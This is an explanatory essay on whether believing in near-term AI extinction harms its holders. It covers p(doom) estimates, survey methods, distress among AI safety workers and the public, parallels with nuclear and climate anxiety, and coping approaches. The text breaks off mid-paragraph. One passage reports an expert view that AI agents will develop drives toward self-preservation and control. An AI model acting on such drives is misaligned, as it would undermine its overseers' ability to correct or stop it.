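# Does believing that AI will soon cause human extinction do harm? Effects on people, communities and priorities

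## The belief, who holds it, and what would count as harm

Belief in extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) is the view that AI systems more capable than people have a substantial chance of killing everyone, possibly within years or decades. In May 2023, many well-known AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, according to Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). The subject reached a much wider audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI systems' aims match human values, then put the chance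 of extinction within ten years above 10%, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The AI safety community consists of the researchers, organisations, funders and campaigners who work to prevent catastrophic outcomes from AI. Its members often share their "p(doom)", their stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and their "timelines", their estimates of when AI will match or exceed humans at most intellectual work.

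"Comparable catastrophe" is a vague phrase, which makes p(doom) vague too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a process that wrecked global institutions would still need some further mechanism to kill the survivors, because people live in scattered places and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees. Someone who expects civilisation to collapse doesn't necessarily expect extinction, and someone who expects humans to live on for centuries under machines they can't control may still report a high p(doom).

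### A probability and a date

The belief has two parts, a probability and a date, so a p(doom) without a date is incomplete. Suppose one person gives 20% by 2100 and another gives 80% by 2035. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each person's hazard rate, *h*, is constant from the end of 2026. This is the probability that the catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before, and the chance of a catastrophe within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. For 20% over 74 years, *h* is about 0.3% a year. For 80% over nine years, it is about 16%, more than fifty times as much.

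If both people start a five-year doctorate, the one who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% by 2100 should expect about a 1.5% chance of it arriving before graduation, which is small beside the ordinary chance of dropping out. For the one who puts it at 80% by 2035, the chance is about 59%. The first person can retrain, found an institution or fund slow research, and otherwise live much as before. The second probably won't see the benefits of anything that takes until after 2035, which leaves work that could matter within a few years, or making the most of the time.

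(A constant hazard rate is a simplification. People who hold the belief usually tie the danger to the arrival of AI that outperforms humans, so that the yearly risk is low until then and high for a while afterwards. A change in somebody's timelines can therefore alter their plans a great deal while their p(doom) stays where it was.)

Public statements often omit the probability or the date, or include a condition that people drop when repeating them. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some from September 2026. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown; his overall estimate could be far lower if he thinks regulation is likely. At the extremes, Field cites the computer scientist Roman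 Yampolskiy at 99% and Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, at effectively zero. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, told the BBC that 10% within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that nobody knows how to estimate it.

### How the estimates are spread

Journalists and campaigners choose whom they quote, so surveys cover a wider range of people, though they have problems of their own. AI Impacts, a research group, has polled AI researchers in four rounds since 2016. It gathered answers for the latest round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, and the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023.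 About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after screening. AI Impacts asked respondents for the chance that future AI progress causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in the previous round, and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

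In the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that the share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on how the question was phrased. Phrasing affected timelines much more. Portfolio reports that in the latest round, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about the automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, they gave 2098 as the even-odds date. The organisers can't fully explain the 56-year gap. The part of the belief about when extinction will happen therefore rests on estimates that depend heavily on the question asked.

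The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the median expert's estimates under two scenarios for AI progress by 2030. If progress is slow and AI is a capable assistant, the probability is 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, the probabilities are 1%, 5% and 10%.

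That last 10% can't be read as agreeing with the AI Impacts median, because the two questions cover different events. A plague that killed a billion people but left the survivors in charge of their future would count only under the Forecasting Research Institute's question, while a permanent takeover by machines that killed no one would count only under the AI Impacts question. The panel's 10% also assumes rapid progress, which the AI Impacts question does not.

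*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a lower threshold for catastrophe and reported higher probabilities. It describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds, with 272 AI experts in late 2025. On a business-as-usual course, they gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, defined as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The panel's 1% was for the deaths of a tenth of humanity, which is over 800 million people.

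Polls of the public need to be read at least as carefully. The blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that in an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53% said AI was "somewhat" or "very" likely to destroy humanity. Members of the public surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 35% probability to an AI event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, compared with 62% from experts and 70% from superforecasters. These results don't necessarily conflict, even though anything that destroys humanity kills more than 50 people, because the 53% is the share of people who picked a verbal label, while the 35% is a probability with a deadline. Nearly a third of Americans expect the world to end in their lifetime, so some of the 53% may have been expressing a general foreboding that has little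 to do with AI.

Other researchers have not asked for probabilities. Field emailed 1,090 people with machine-learning experience, mostly authors at one large conference, and 111 of them rated their agreement with nine statements. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These opinions are compatible, and at least a fifth of the sample must hold both, since the shares add up to 120%. Field found two clusters of belief, one in which AI is a tool that has no goals of its own and can be switched off if it misbehaves, and another in which it is an agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Safety researchers' agreement that the risks are overstated averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. The safety researchers'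 average comes from only about ten people, most of them from a single fellowship in Cambridge.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) moved further from forecasting and included an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In June and July 2024, the survey team invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers and kept 4,260 responses, about 4% of those invited. Existential risk was named by 3% of respondents, malicious use by 10.6%, misuse by 9.9% and misinformation by 8.8%. Another 4% worried about keeping AI aligned with human values or under control. The team coded these worries separately, though they may overlap with existential ones.

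The 3% doesn't contradict the AI Impacts figures, though it is often used to argue against them. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance gives survival 90%, and may well worry more about fraud that is already happening. Portfolio makes much the same point. Equally, a median of 10% doesn't mean that the typical AI researcher lives in fear. O'Donovan and colleagues have a stronger objection to the AI Impacts method, which is that asking for a number treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how unsure and varied they are. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, defends its method in AI Impacts' *FAQ* and blames some of the criticism on misunderstandings. But requiring a number does hide some views, because a median leaves out anyone who thinks no estimate is possible. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports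 that when the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers about an AI catastrophe before 2050, three mathematics professors said 60–80%, others said the risk was low, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to give an estimate.

Believers and sceptics seem to differ mostly in what they expect, not in what they value. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. They found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed mainly over forecasts and over cause and effect. LeCun and Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree about the present state of the technology, but they differ over how fast capability will arrive and whether humanity could recover from failures. Podcast guests are an unusual sample. Still, if the disagreement is about the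 world, an estimate can be too high or too low, and it makes sense to ask what harm an error would do.

### What would count as harm

A belief does harm if somebody ends up worse off than they would have been without it. Expecting catastrophe soon can cause dread, which can grow into functional impairment, meaning distress strong enough to interfere with work, sleep, study or relationships. Dread may also lead people to act or to give up, depending in part on their perceived control, which is how far they think their own actions, or those of a group, can change the outcome. Expecting extinction soon also changes whether a degree, a savings plan or a family seems worth starting. People who share the belief gather in the same workplaces and social circles, where expressing doubt may become awkward and a few people may decide that the stakes excuse extreme acts. Their warnings may draw public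 attention, and may reduce public trust if they seem to fail. Funders who accept the belief move money and staff from other problems to AI.

Some of these harms occur whether or not the belief is true. Others occur only if its holders over-estimate the risk, meaning that they give it a higher probability than the available evidence warrants. A researcher who puts extinction at 20% and lies awake over it loses the same sleep whether the evidence warrants 20% or 0.2%. But suppose a donor who also believes 20% moves a million dollars from malaria prevention to AI safety. The money may be very well spent if 20% is about right, but if 0.2% is right, children may die of malaria for the sake of a much smaller reduction in risk than the donor supposed. A psychologist can study the researcher's lost sleep without any opinion about AI, but assessing the donation requires one. That assessment must also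 include the harm from under-estimating the risk, which could be enormous.

A belief can make people miserable and still be true, as an accurate cancer diagnosis can. Critics of the AI safety community sometimes overlook this and infer from people's misery that something must be wrong with what they think. Distress can distort judgement, which is a good reason to check a frightened person's arguments carefully, but that requires examining the arguments themselves.

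Nor would an uneventful 2036 show that somebody who had said "20% by 2035" was wrong. If 20% was the right number, nothing happens four times out of five. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes, survival can occur even when people judged it unlikely, and extinction can follow a low estimate. Survival does carry some information. Suppose an observer begins undecided between a forecaster who said 20% and one who said 1%. When the date passes quietly, the odds shift towards the lower estimate by 0.99 to 0.80, which takes the observer from 50% to about 55% in its favour. Had the rival forecast been 80%, the ratio would be 0.99 to 0.20 and the observer would reach about 83%. So the quiet years would count heavily against "80% by 2035" and hardly at all against "20% by 2035". (Extinction also has the peculiarity that nobody would be left to score it, so the pessimists can never collect a win.)

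One can show that an estimate is too high by examining the evidence its holder had at the time, or by testing the holder's calibration on many smaller predictions, such as past forecasts of AI progress. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen.

### Who ends up in the sample

It is hard to tell whether the belief causes harm, even without taking a view on AI. Suppose a study finds that people with a high p(doom) sleep badly. The belief may be keeping them awake. But people who were already anxious may also find the belief more convincing, or seek out places where others discuss it. The link would then be a selection effect, which is a pattern produced by who enters a group or answers a survey rather than by the thing being studied. Their jobs could also be the cause, since many of them work long hours on short contracts in a field where everybody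 feels they are running out of time.

In a survey of experts, Field found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with the concepts of AI safety, and suggests starting with better teaching of those concepts. That may be right, but people who are already worried have more reason to read the literature, so concern could lead to familiarity instead. Recruitment can also skew results. The nonprofit Palisade Research filmed current and former employees of leading AI laboratories talking about extinction, and found them through its own contacts. It acknowledges that the people who agreed were mainly those with something to say, and that members of safety teams are over-represented, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. By contrast, AI Impacts' organisers think their survey probably reaches too few researchers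 at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to at the venues it samples.

A comparison group would settle whether the belief causes harm. It could be people of similar age, temperament and working conditions who don't hold the belief, or the same people before they came to hold it. Studies usually have neither. Random assignment can also create comparable groups, and Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four passages, including a vivid near-future scenario and a magazine article that mentioned neither extinction nor human-level AI. But the follow-up questions covered participants' opinions about AI and not their sleep.

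## Effects on mental health

Much of the evidence on how belief in extinction from AI affects mental health comes from people who already feel distressed. Luisa Rodriguez hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers tackling global problems. For a 2026 episode, she spoke to a couple of therapists whose patients mostly work on existential risks. She learned that some of these patients live in a chronic, low-grade state of emergency. Therapists only meet people who seek help, so they can describe this distress but not say how common it is.

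### How the belief could cause distress

The proposed explanation is that people become vigilant when they judge a threat to be both large and near. Spencer Greenberg, who founded the self-improvement site ClearerThinking.org and was Rodriguez's guest, describes this vigilance as preparation for drastic action. It helps a person escaping from a fire. But somebody who expects a catastrophe by 2035 may stay on alert for nine years, and Greenberg thinks this damages their health and makes them worse at their work. How soon people expect the catastrophe seems to matter, as well as how likely they think it is. One person sought counselling after their timelines shortened by about 20 years in a few months, and likened the experience to an uncertain terminal diagnosis.

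Low perceived control probably makes the fear worse. A person who fears a heart attack can stop smoking, while most people who fear AI can do little beyond writing to a politician. In the psychiatric review *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, Jo (2026) describes fear of an AI catastrophe as distress about a threat that people find hard to predict, influence or control, and adds that low tolerance of uncertainty may reinforce this distress. The argument relies much more on the extensive research into anxiety in general than on studies of people who expect extinction.

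The threat also has no clear end. Unlike someone waiting for a biopsy result, a person who puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 20% may live with that estimate for the rest of their life, revising it whenever a company releases a more capable model. People who work on the problem also have no natural limit to their workload. One wrote in a survey Greenberg ran that "no amount of work registers as enough".

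Uncertainty encourages people to keep checking the news. Greenberg compares them to a friend who flies regularly but is still terrified of it. The friend studies the weather forecast and cancels if it looks doubtful, so he learns from each safe flight only that flying is safe if he checks the weather obsessively, and he stays afraid. Greenberg guesses that at least 97% of the time, a frightening article about AI reminds its reader of a danger they already knew about. Rodriguez replied that flying is safe and existential risks are not, but that reading every update doesn't make anybody safer. There is only slight evidence that checking causes fear. *Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)*, a survey of Czech university students, reports a weak correlation between fear of nuclear war and how often students followed news of the war, but this may be because frightened people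 read more news.

Isolation is the last part of the mechanism. The therapists' patients feel cut off from friends and relatives who think they are alarmist or suspect they have joined a cult. People who share the belief can also fall out over whether superintelligent AI is two years away or 20, or whether it is acceptable to do safety research at a company such as OpenAI. Someone who thinks a friend's job makes extinction more likely will find it hard to treat the disagreement as an ordinary one.

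The belief can also make people feel better. Rodriguez remembers feeling a kind of high when she first took existential risks seriously, because she had learned something important that few people were acting on. The therapists told her this is common. Greenberg attributes the appeal to a sense of having special knowledge, a meaningful task and a community to share them with. Some people in his survey said their anxiety fell once they started working on the problem. A couple complained that the questionnaire let them report how difficult the work had been for their mental health, but not that it had helped.

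A survey that records only difficulties can't show whether people are worse off overall. A sense of purpose may also relieve one kind of distress while worsening another. Rodriguez suspects that her guilt about resting comes partly from feeling that she is one of the few people who could make a difference. If she thought her work didn't matter, she might feel less guilty but more hopeless.

### The Greenberg survey

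Greenberg's team surveyed people who work on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and other high-impact causes, including building the effective altruism community. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, and is a main source of money and staff for AI safety.) Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out. Rodriguez (2026), in a written summary of the episode, gives the total as about 80. Most respondents were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. They picked their difficulties from a list, and the median respondent picked six.

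| Difficulty | Share who reported it |
|---|---|
| Trouble switching off or keeping boundaries around work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome, a private fear of not being good enough | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry about the work | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties connected to the work | 28% |
| Fear of death, for themselves or others | 22% |

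Of the respondents, 52% said that these difficulties made them at least moderately less effective, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Yet very few appeared to have an anxiety disorder or major depression. Greenberg's plausible explanation is that people can struggle a good deal without meeting the criteria for either.

The most common problems are also typical of people who work too hard. Hopelessness and fear of death, which seem most closely related to the belief itself, rank near the bottom of the table. Respondents mentioned both even less often when they had no list to choose from. For example, 22% ticked fear of death, but only about 9% mentioned it when Greenberg's team asked an open question about their difficulties. Loneliness and relationship problems also came up less often in response to the open question, with about 13% mentioning them. With a list, people remember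 problems they had forgotten, but they are also more likely to tick problems that hardly bother them.

The percentages are rough. Even a random sample of 80 would give the 54% for anxiety a margin of error of about 11 points either way, and these respondents chose to take part. People who are struggling may be more likely to take part, which would raise the figures, while those who burned out and left the field would be missing, which would lower them. The figures also combine several causes. An animal welfare worker who can't forget footage from a slaughterhouse and a researcher who expects to die in 2030 would both count toward the 54%.

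### Is it the subject or the job?

After Greenberg discussed the results, one critic compared them with figures for early-career academics, found with a chatbot's help. In a survey of 6,320 doctoral students by the journal *Nature*, 78% ranked difficulty maintaining work-life balance among their top five concerns. In another *Nature* survey, of about 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns, slightly more than the 45% in Greenberg's sample who had considered cutting back or leaving. Academics could have these problems without worrying about extinction. The critic suggested that AI safety has become a familiar kind of workplace, where ambitious young people work long hours, compete for status and don't know where their next job will come from. People in the field might prefer to blame the exceptional importance of their work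 because that explanation is more flattering.

Somebody else drew the opposite conclusion from the comparison. They argued that academia makes people miserable through poor pay, too many applicants and insecure jobs, whereas AI safety is comparatively well funded. If AI safety workers are just as distressed without those pressures, something else must be distressing them, and years of thinking about catastrophe would be an obvious candidate. The critic answered that much of the AI safety workforce moves between short fellowships and temporary grants, so their jobs may be even less secure than a postdoc's.

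The critic is right that the reply depends on a doubtful premise about job security. But the original comparison is also weak, because the surveys asked about different things and even identical rates could have different causes. Someone can tick "anxiety or worry" on a list without having clinically significant symptoms. On the most similar measures, people working on high-impact causes seem better off than academics. A meta-analysis of nine studies found clinically significant depressive symptoms in 24% of doctoral students, while Greenberg found few likely disorders of any kind in the high-impact group.

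The effects of the job are also hard to separate from those of its subject because the belief may change the job. A researcher who expects AI to outperform humans within three years has a reason to work weekends and to choose a three-month contract over a slow, secure career, and colleagues who share the belief may expect this of them. Even if a study found no difference in distress between safety researchers and other scientists with the same hours and contracts, the belief could still cause harm by leading researchers to work long hours.

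To settle this, a study would therefore need to record p(doom), timelines, hours, pay and contract length separately, and use the anxiety and depression questionnaires already used with academics. It would follow everybody who enters a programme, including those who later leave, rather than rely on people who volunteer for a study of mental health. A good comparison group would be machine-learning researchers on similar contracts who consider extinction very unlikely. Repeated surveys would help most, because if the belief itself is doing harm, news that shortens people's timelines should raise distress most among those whose estimates moved furthest, even though their jobs are the same as a month before.

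Such a study would also have to be much larger. It would need about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between depression rates of 20% and 30% at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

### People outside the field

People who don't work on AI safety avoid the field's working conditions, but they also don't get the relief of doing something about the problem. In 2023 a content writer began to worry that ChatGPT would take her job. While looking for information, she came across an interview with Geoffrey Hinton that made her fear for her life. She spent a month looking for an expert consensus that things would be fine, but didn't find one. By the time she wrote about her experience, she was spending every free moment looking up other people's p(doom) and timelines, which she compared to getting diagnoses from about 30 different doctors. Her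 friends and family thought the subject was ridiculous. She had no technical skills to offer, and she was struggling to motivate herself to save money or look for a job she liked.

Nearly every part of the proposed mechanism appears in her account. But she also described herself as prone to existential anxiety, with a history of getting worked up over worst-case scenarios. This anxiety may have made the belief frightening to her, or it may have led her to frightening beliefs in the first place.

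A student who ran a university effective altruism group had accepted the arguments about AI for some time before they had much emotional effect. The student then became depressed, deferred exams and lost the motivation to work. The student had a history of obsessive rumination, was facing other difficulties at the time, and warned readers against generalising. Still, the student's estimate of the risk hardly seems to have changed when the distress began. If that is common, a person's p(doom) will be a poor guide to whether they are suffering.

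Such accounts show what can happen, but not how often. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, collected more of them from two Reddit communities, one about the dangers of AI and the other about addiction to chatbots. They used language models to sort posts from 2023 to 2025 into 14 themes. Existential risk and misaligned AI accounted for 146 posts, or 12.3% of the 1,185 in the theme counts, although the paper gives a total of 2,428 posts. Posts about losing control to AI showed more fear than those about dependence on chatbots, which showed more sadness and disgust. One user had become "genuinely terrified" after following expert discussion of AI risk and described panic about dying young.

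Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit may over-represent extreme experiences and that their study can't establish how common the distress is or what causes it. But they also write that exposure to speculation about AI risk is enough to trigger panic in some users, particularly younger ones. Anonymous posts can't support that claim, because a person who panics after a podcast may have been close to panic already, and the researchers had no reliable information about users' ages.

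The most alarming figures, from a survey in Saudi Arabia, are nearly worthless as a measure of how many people fear extinction from AI. *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* (Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues, 2024) reports that 96% of 300 people surveyed in the second half of 2023 had a fear of death in connection with AI, and 93% a fear of condemnation. The researchers recruited a convenience sample through social media. They used a general questionnaire about existential anxiety, with items such as often thinking anxiously about death, and added a phrase about recent developments in AI to the start of each item. No comparison group answered the questions without that phrase, so the survey can't show how much of the anxiety was related to AI. Nearly half of the respondents (47.7%) said they were unaware of recent AI such as ChatGPT.

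In a review, Jo divides AI anxiety into five types: fear of catastrophe, worry about keeping up, worry about losing one's job, worry about being monitored or judged by opaque systems, and unease about the blurring line between people and machines. AI anxiety is not an established diagnosis, and Jo describes the evidence that it causes psychiatric symptoms as limited. One study in the review, of 217 Romanian adults, linked stress from AI technology to anxiety, but it measured both at a single time and used a general scale of technology stress, on which a person could score highly because they struggled with new software.

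### Lessons from nuclear war and climate change

Unlike research on the fear of AI, research on the fear of nuclear war includes a study that followed people for years. *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders* (Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues, 2004) surveyed 1,518 pupils at ten Finnish high schools in the weeks before the Gulf War of January 1991. The pupils, whose average age was just under 17, reported how often they had feared nuclear war in the previous four weeks. About half agreed to be followed up, and 92% of those eligible responded in 1995. The researchers excluded anyone who had used mental health services in 1991 or earlier, which left 626 people. They used the General Health Questionnaire, a standard screening test, to identify likely cases of common disorders such as anxiety and depression.

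In 1995, 24% of those who had never feared nuclear war in those four weeks were likely cases, compared with 32% of those who had feared it less than once a week and 42% of those who had feared it at least weekly. Poikolainen and colleagues adjusted for two other predictors, a general tendency to anxiety and what they call an immature defence style, meaning habits such as denial or blaming others. After adjustment, pupils with at least weekly fear had about twice the odds of being a likely case as pupils with none (the odds ratio is 2.05 in the abstract and 2.01 in the results table). An odds ratio overstates the difference in risk when an outcome is this common, and the unadjusted shares differ by a factor of about 1.7. For fear less than once a week, the adjusted increase was small enough to be due to chance.

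The adjustment lowered the odds ratio only slightly, from 2.27, which the researchers take as a sign that other differences between the pupils don't explain the link. But a general tendency to anxiety predicted later problems much more strongly, with an odds ratio of about 4.5 between the highest and lowest groups. The first survey also didn't include the screening test, so some pupils may already have been unwell without having sought help. Poikolainen and colleagues leave open whether the fear contributed to later disorders or was an early sign of a vulnerability that would have produced them anyway.

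The study is useful for AI mainly because it shows that frequent fear of an annihilating event can identify young people who will be struggling years later. It is less informative about belief, because the pupils reported how often they feared nuclear war, not how likely they thought it was. Someone can have a p(doom) of 50% and go weeks without thinking about it. The pupils were also children living through a short international crisis, whereas most people in Greenberg's survey are adults who deal with their subject every working day.

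A much larger survey of 3,091 German adults, conducted in March 2022 soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, shows a weaker link. *Fear of war and mental health in Germany* (Hajek, Kretzler and König, 2022) found that fear of nuclear war was associated with higher odds of probable depression (odds ratio 1.22). Fear of conventional war had nearly the same association (1.25). This similarity suggests that the prospect of total destruction may not be uniquely damaging, though both fears may simply be more common among depressed people.

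Climate change is a more recent comparison, and many people hold a belief about it that resembles a high p(doom). In 2021, Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, including Finland, India, Nigeria and the United States. According to *Hope and Fear*, a paper on adolescents in northern California, 59% of Hickman's respondents were very or extremely worried about climate change, 75% found the future frightening and 45% thought their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives. *How children make sense of climate change* reports that 56% believed "humanity is doomed".

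These shares imply that at least a tenth of the sample thought humanity was doomed without reporting any harm to their daily lives, and the true proportion could be far higher. So even a very bleak belief doesn't always impair daily functioning. The 45% who did report such harm shouldn't all be treated as ill, either. In *‘There’s no helpline’*, a study of services for young people with climate distress, both young people and professionals regarded a certain amount of worry as healthy. Definitions of "climate anxiety" also vary, according to a *Scoping review* of research on children and young adults, so percentages from different surveys may not be comparable.

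Hickman's respondents judged for themselves, and only once, whether their feelings about the climate had affected their lives. Somebody with depression may blame the climate for a bad year that had other causes. Their situation also differs from that of people who fear AI. Climate change is already doing visible damage, and 84% of the sample were at least somewhat worried, so a frightened teenager could easily find others who felt the same, while the content writer could not. But a young person who worries about the climate can expect decades of gradual harm, and may feel less urgency than somebody with three-year AI timelines.

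*International Conference on Population and Development (ICPD) Programme of Action*, a paper on population policy and the climate, reports that distress was higher among young people who thought their governments were responding inadequately and who felt betrayed by them. This result may apply to AI better than the percentages do. If it does, distress will depend partly on whether governments and companies seem to be taking the danger seriously, and two people who think extinction equally likely could feel very differently about it. This is a guess based on a correlation from another subject, but a survey could easily test it.

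### What appears to help

In cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a common treatment for anxiety, patients often weigh the evidence for a frightening thought. A patient who worries that an unanswered message means a friend dislikes them, for example, lists the evidence on each side and usually feels better. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that this exercise tends to fail with people who work on existential risk. They have often spent years studying the evidence and concluded that the danger is real, so reviewing it with a therapist who has never studied the subject brings no relief. They may also feel that the therapist doesn't believe them.

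Jo nevertheless recommends CBT for AI anxiety, to correct habits such as catastrophic thinking and overestimating probabilities. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Jo's worked example is a patient who thinks AI will completely replace their job, and who may never have considered which parts of it are hard to automate. A therapist has less basis for correcting a patient who gives extinction a 10% chance, since many of the AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave at least that chance to extinction or something as bad. Weighing evidence can still help people who have gone from thinking extinction likely to thinking it certain. Greenberg regards such certainty as overconfidence, and people who see even a small chance of survival still have something to work for.

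A therapist can also ask whether the fear is useful, without disputing the patient's estimate of the risk. Greenberg borrows a thought experiment from the psychiatrist David Burns, in which patients imagine a dial that controls how strongly they feel an emotion. Most people who believe in the danger would keep some fear, and they may resist a therapist who seems to want to remove all of it. Rodriguez, who had been defending her fear as proportionate to the facts, realised at once that she would turn hers down a long way.

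Greenberg and Jo both recommend acceptance without giving up. In Greenberg's example, a patient who is probably dying but has some chance of survival can admit that death is likely and still follow every treatment, and may follow it better without putting energy into denial. Acceptance and commitment therapy, which Jo covers, teaches people to notice a thought as a thought ("I am having the thought that AI will ruin my life") and to carry on with what they value while still anxious. However, the student who came to feel the danger some time after accepting the arguments came to think that people prone to rumination do better to keep some emotional distance than to dwell on the danger in order to accept it, provided they can still act on what they believe.

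Other advice is more practical. Greenberg reads one news story a day, from a service that picks the most important, and suggests that people in fast-moving fields choose a few trusted sources and ignore the rest. Jo also advises against searching for AI news before bed. For hopelessness, Greenberg suggests behavioural activation, a treatment for depression that doesn't require patients to decide whether life has a point. They schedule activities they used to enjoy, predict how much they will enjoy them, and compare the prediction with what happened. They usually enjoy the activities more than they expected.

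He advises people who feel isolated to talk about how they feel rather than whether they are right. A sister who thinks AI extinction is nonsense may still sympathise with a sibling who finds their job upsetting, as long as they don't argue about timelines. Rodriguez doubted that this would work with all of her friends and relatives.

Among people who had tried each thing, respondents to the Greenberg survey were most likely to name therapy, medication, and talking to friends and family as most helpful. They advised newcomers to keep up friendships outside the field and to act at the first signs of burnout. These suggestions are sensible, but they come mostly from people who were still in their jobs. Therapy may also seem more helpful than it was, because people tend to start it when they feel at their worst, and many would have improved somewhat anyway.

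Only trials with a comparison group can separate the effect of a programme from that kind of recovery, and Jo describes intervention studies of AI anxiety as limited. Research on other kinds of distress supports the treatments Jo lists, but they need testing on AI anxiety. Rethink Wellbeing, a nonprofit that runs peer-led CBT groups, says that results from earlier groups of ambitious altruists suggest a potential gain of four to eight working hours a week. This is the provider's own estimate, made without a comparison group. Extra working hours are also a questionable measure of success, since the most common complaint in the Greenberg survey was an inability to stop working.

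## Whether the belief leads to action or resignation

People who expect a catastrophe may be moved to act because so much is at stake. Or they may feel that effort is pointless, since campaigning for a new law does little good if everybody will be dead before it passes. Most people in Greenberg's survey had trouble switching off from work, which fits the first prediction. The second fits the content writer who came to fear for her life and struggled to motivate herself even to save money.

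The belief may also change very little. Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) describes an Ipsos poll from May 2012, in which one in seven people around the world said the end was near. About 8% expected it that December, when the Mayan calendar reset. Few people seem to have taken out large loans that they expected never to repay, which suggests that the 8% didn't really believe it. This inference is based on how normal life looked in 2012, not on data about what those 8% did. Still, some people who tell a pollster that AI will destroy humanity may believe it in the same half-hearted way.

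### Threat and control

The communication researcher Kim Witte combined the two predictions in her 1992 extended parallel process model, which she developed to explain why some frightening health campaigns work and others fail. In the model, people first judge how severe a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor or remote, they ignore it. If it frightens them, they consider whether any action would work against it and whether they could take that action themselves. People who answer yes to both try to reduce the danger, while the rest try to reduce their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or getting angry with whoever raised it.

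Perceived control consists of believing that you can take an action and believing that it would work. People who fear AI can lack either belief. Many could write to a politician but doubt that a letter would make a difference. A machine-learning student may think that safety research could prevent a catastrophe but not feel talented enough to do it.

If Witte is right, a high p(doom) can lead to either action or resignation. Resignation doesn't follow logically from it, because reducing the chance of extinction from 90% to 89% saves as many lives in expectation as reducing it from 10% to 9%. To conclude that effort is pointless, a person also has to believe that their effort won't change the probability.

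The University of Michigan's Center for Political Studies describes an "apocalyptic mindset" as the belief that America's future is both bleak and uncontrollable. Research on people with this mindset would probably find a lot of resignation, because the definition excludes anyone who thinks the future is bleak but can still be changed.

### What people who expect the end support

Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common*, measured threat and control separately. They ran six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada, then surveyed 1,409 Americans from six religious and nonreligious groups, with their hypotheses and analysis plan registered in advance. Their 25-item questionnaire covers five dimensions of belief about the end of the world: how near it is, whether humans will cause it, whether a divine or supernatural force will cause it,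 how much personal control the respondent has over it, and whether it will be good or bad.

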